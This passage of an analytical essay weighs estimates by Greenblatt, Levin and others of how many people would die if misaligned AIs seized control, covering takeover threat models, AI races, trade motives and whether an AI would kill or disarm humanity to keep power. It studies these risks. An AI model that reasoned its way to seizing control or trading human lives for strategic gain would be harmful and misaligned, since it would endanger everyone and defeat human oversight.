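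Competition threatens the rule too, because an AI that keeps it may lose to one without such a rule. A weighted AI could harm some people to win and save the rest. Whether that is better depends on the AI being right about the danger, and being in a race gives it a motive to believe that it is.

The commenter expects respect for boundaries to survive when AIs redesign themselves, because messy AIs wouldn't build successors that violate their own principles. Habryka's worry also applies here, because "existing" and "harm" are human concepts, and an AI that refines them may end up with a rule that is still firm but no longer protects anybody.

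### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, turns these considerations into probabilities. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He thinks there is an 85% chance that they have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, locked in a race or careless. The chance that people survive the industrial expansion is then

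0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70%.

He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the motivation is large, meaning a weight above a thousandth, and he expects this would overcome most of the obstacles. Adjusting for this reduces the 20% to about 15% and raises the chance of survival to 72%. He also adjusts for the possibility that the AIs might not want to expand quickly, and ends up with a 25% chance that the expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

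According to the table, a thousandth is enough for an AI that discounts at 1% a year, but an AI racing an equal rival would need about 30 times as much. So Greenblatt may be too optimistic about what a large motivation achieves. But even if large motivations didn't help at all, his estimate of the chance of mass death, before his last adjustment, would rise only from 28% to 32%.

The other two inputs matter much more. One commenter put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15%, with only about 1% of it coming from preferences the AI picks up in training. Replacing 85% with 10 to 15% raises the chance of mass death from the expansion to about 90%. If a reader accepts the 85% but thinks races and impatience are as likely as not, the chance of mass death is 57%.

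Greenblatt's 85% also includes motives other than kindness. In the comments he guessed that about 60% of it comes from trade. For example, aliens the AI meets later might trade for humans it has kept alive. He also counts bargains with agents too distant to contact, where each side can only predict what the other will do. Soares has said one version of this idea looks like mumbo-jumbo to him.

Trade would protect people least when an AI is impatient or racing rivals, which is when they most need protection. An AI that discounts at 1% a year would place practically no value on goods that aliens deliver in a million years. In a race, the buyers would have to compensate the AI for losing at least 3% of everything it could have won. So trade mainly gives patient AIs without rivals another reason to spare people, and very slight kindness was already enough for those AIs.

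Scarcity is only part of Greenblatt's total. He adds an 8% chance that AIs actively want to do something to people that kills many of them, with a 4% chance that this kills everyone. If the expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Overall, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die.

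These figures are very rough. A commenter under Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people, gave one third when somebody asked why, and later edited the estimate to 20%. Greenblatt says that whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people probably shouldn't change anyone's plans much, since it would be terrible either way.

### Would people fight first?

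John Clark Levin, who wrote a response to Greenblatt's notes, thinks that few people would die as a mere side effect of industry, because they would resist desperately if, for example, the oceans were about to boil. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat, so conflict would decide their fate before scarcity could.

Levin argues that people would die as a side effect of the AI's expansion only if its concern for them fell within an oddly narrow range. It would have to care enough to disarm humanity without killing anyone, which is probably harder than using lethal force, but not enough to mind if its factories killed billions afterwards.

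How much an AI would have to care about people supports his view here. Suppose an AI has a 99.9% chance of keeping control if it kills everyone and a 99% chance if it disarms them peacefully. Sparing them loses it about 0.9% of everything it could expect, which is 600 million times what a patient AI without rivals loses from a month's delay. If it cares enough to accept that risk, it cares more than enough to leave people their farmland and climate. An AI that cares enough to leave people those things, but not enough to accept the risk, would kill them during the takeover, so none would be left for its expansion to starve. A patient AI without rivals should therefore almost never disarm people peacefully and then let its industry kill them.

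Levin also expects few outcomes between almost everyone surviving and almost everyone dying, because hospitals and armies limit the damage while they function, and deaths rise sharply once they fail. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of those with any deaths kill everyone on board. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence leaves nobody alive or only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

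These numbers fit together only if nearly every takeover is deadly. Counting half of humanity as dead in the middle case gives

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5)/0.37 ≈ 0.89,

so the 63% must consist almost entirely of futures without a takeover. Greenblatt disagrees on exactly this point. He notes that human coups tend to kill few people, and that an AI which gains control gradually might only provoke a stronger response by killing. Another commenter replied that coup leaders need a population to rule over, whereas an AI wouldn't. That weakens the comparison, but avoiding resistance is a good reason to keep a coup bloodless whether or not the victors need subjects.

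Levin's argument also has little bearing on a takeover that people don't notice or don't oppose. If people voluntarily hand the economy to AIs, nobody has to disarm them, and the AIs never face a choice that only a fairly caring AI would make in people's favour. Competing AIs could then expand until people couldn't afford food. People would probably resist at that point, as they do unsuccessfully in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario.
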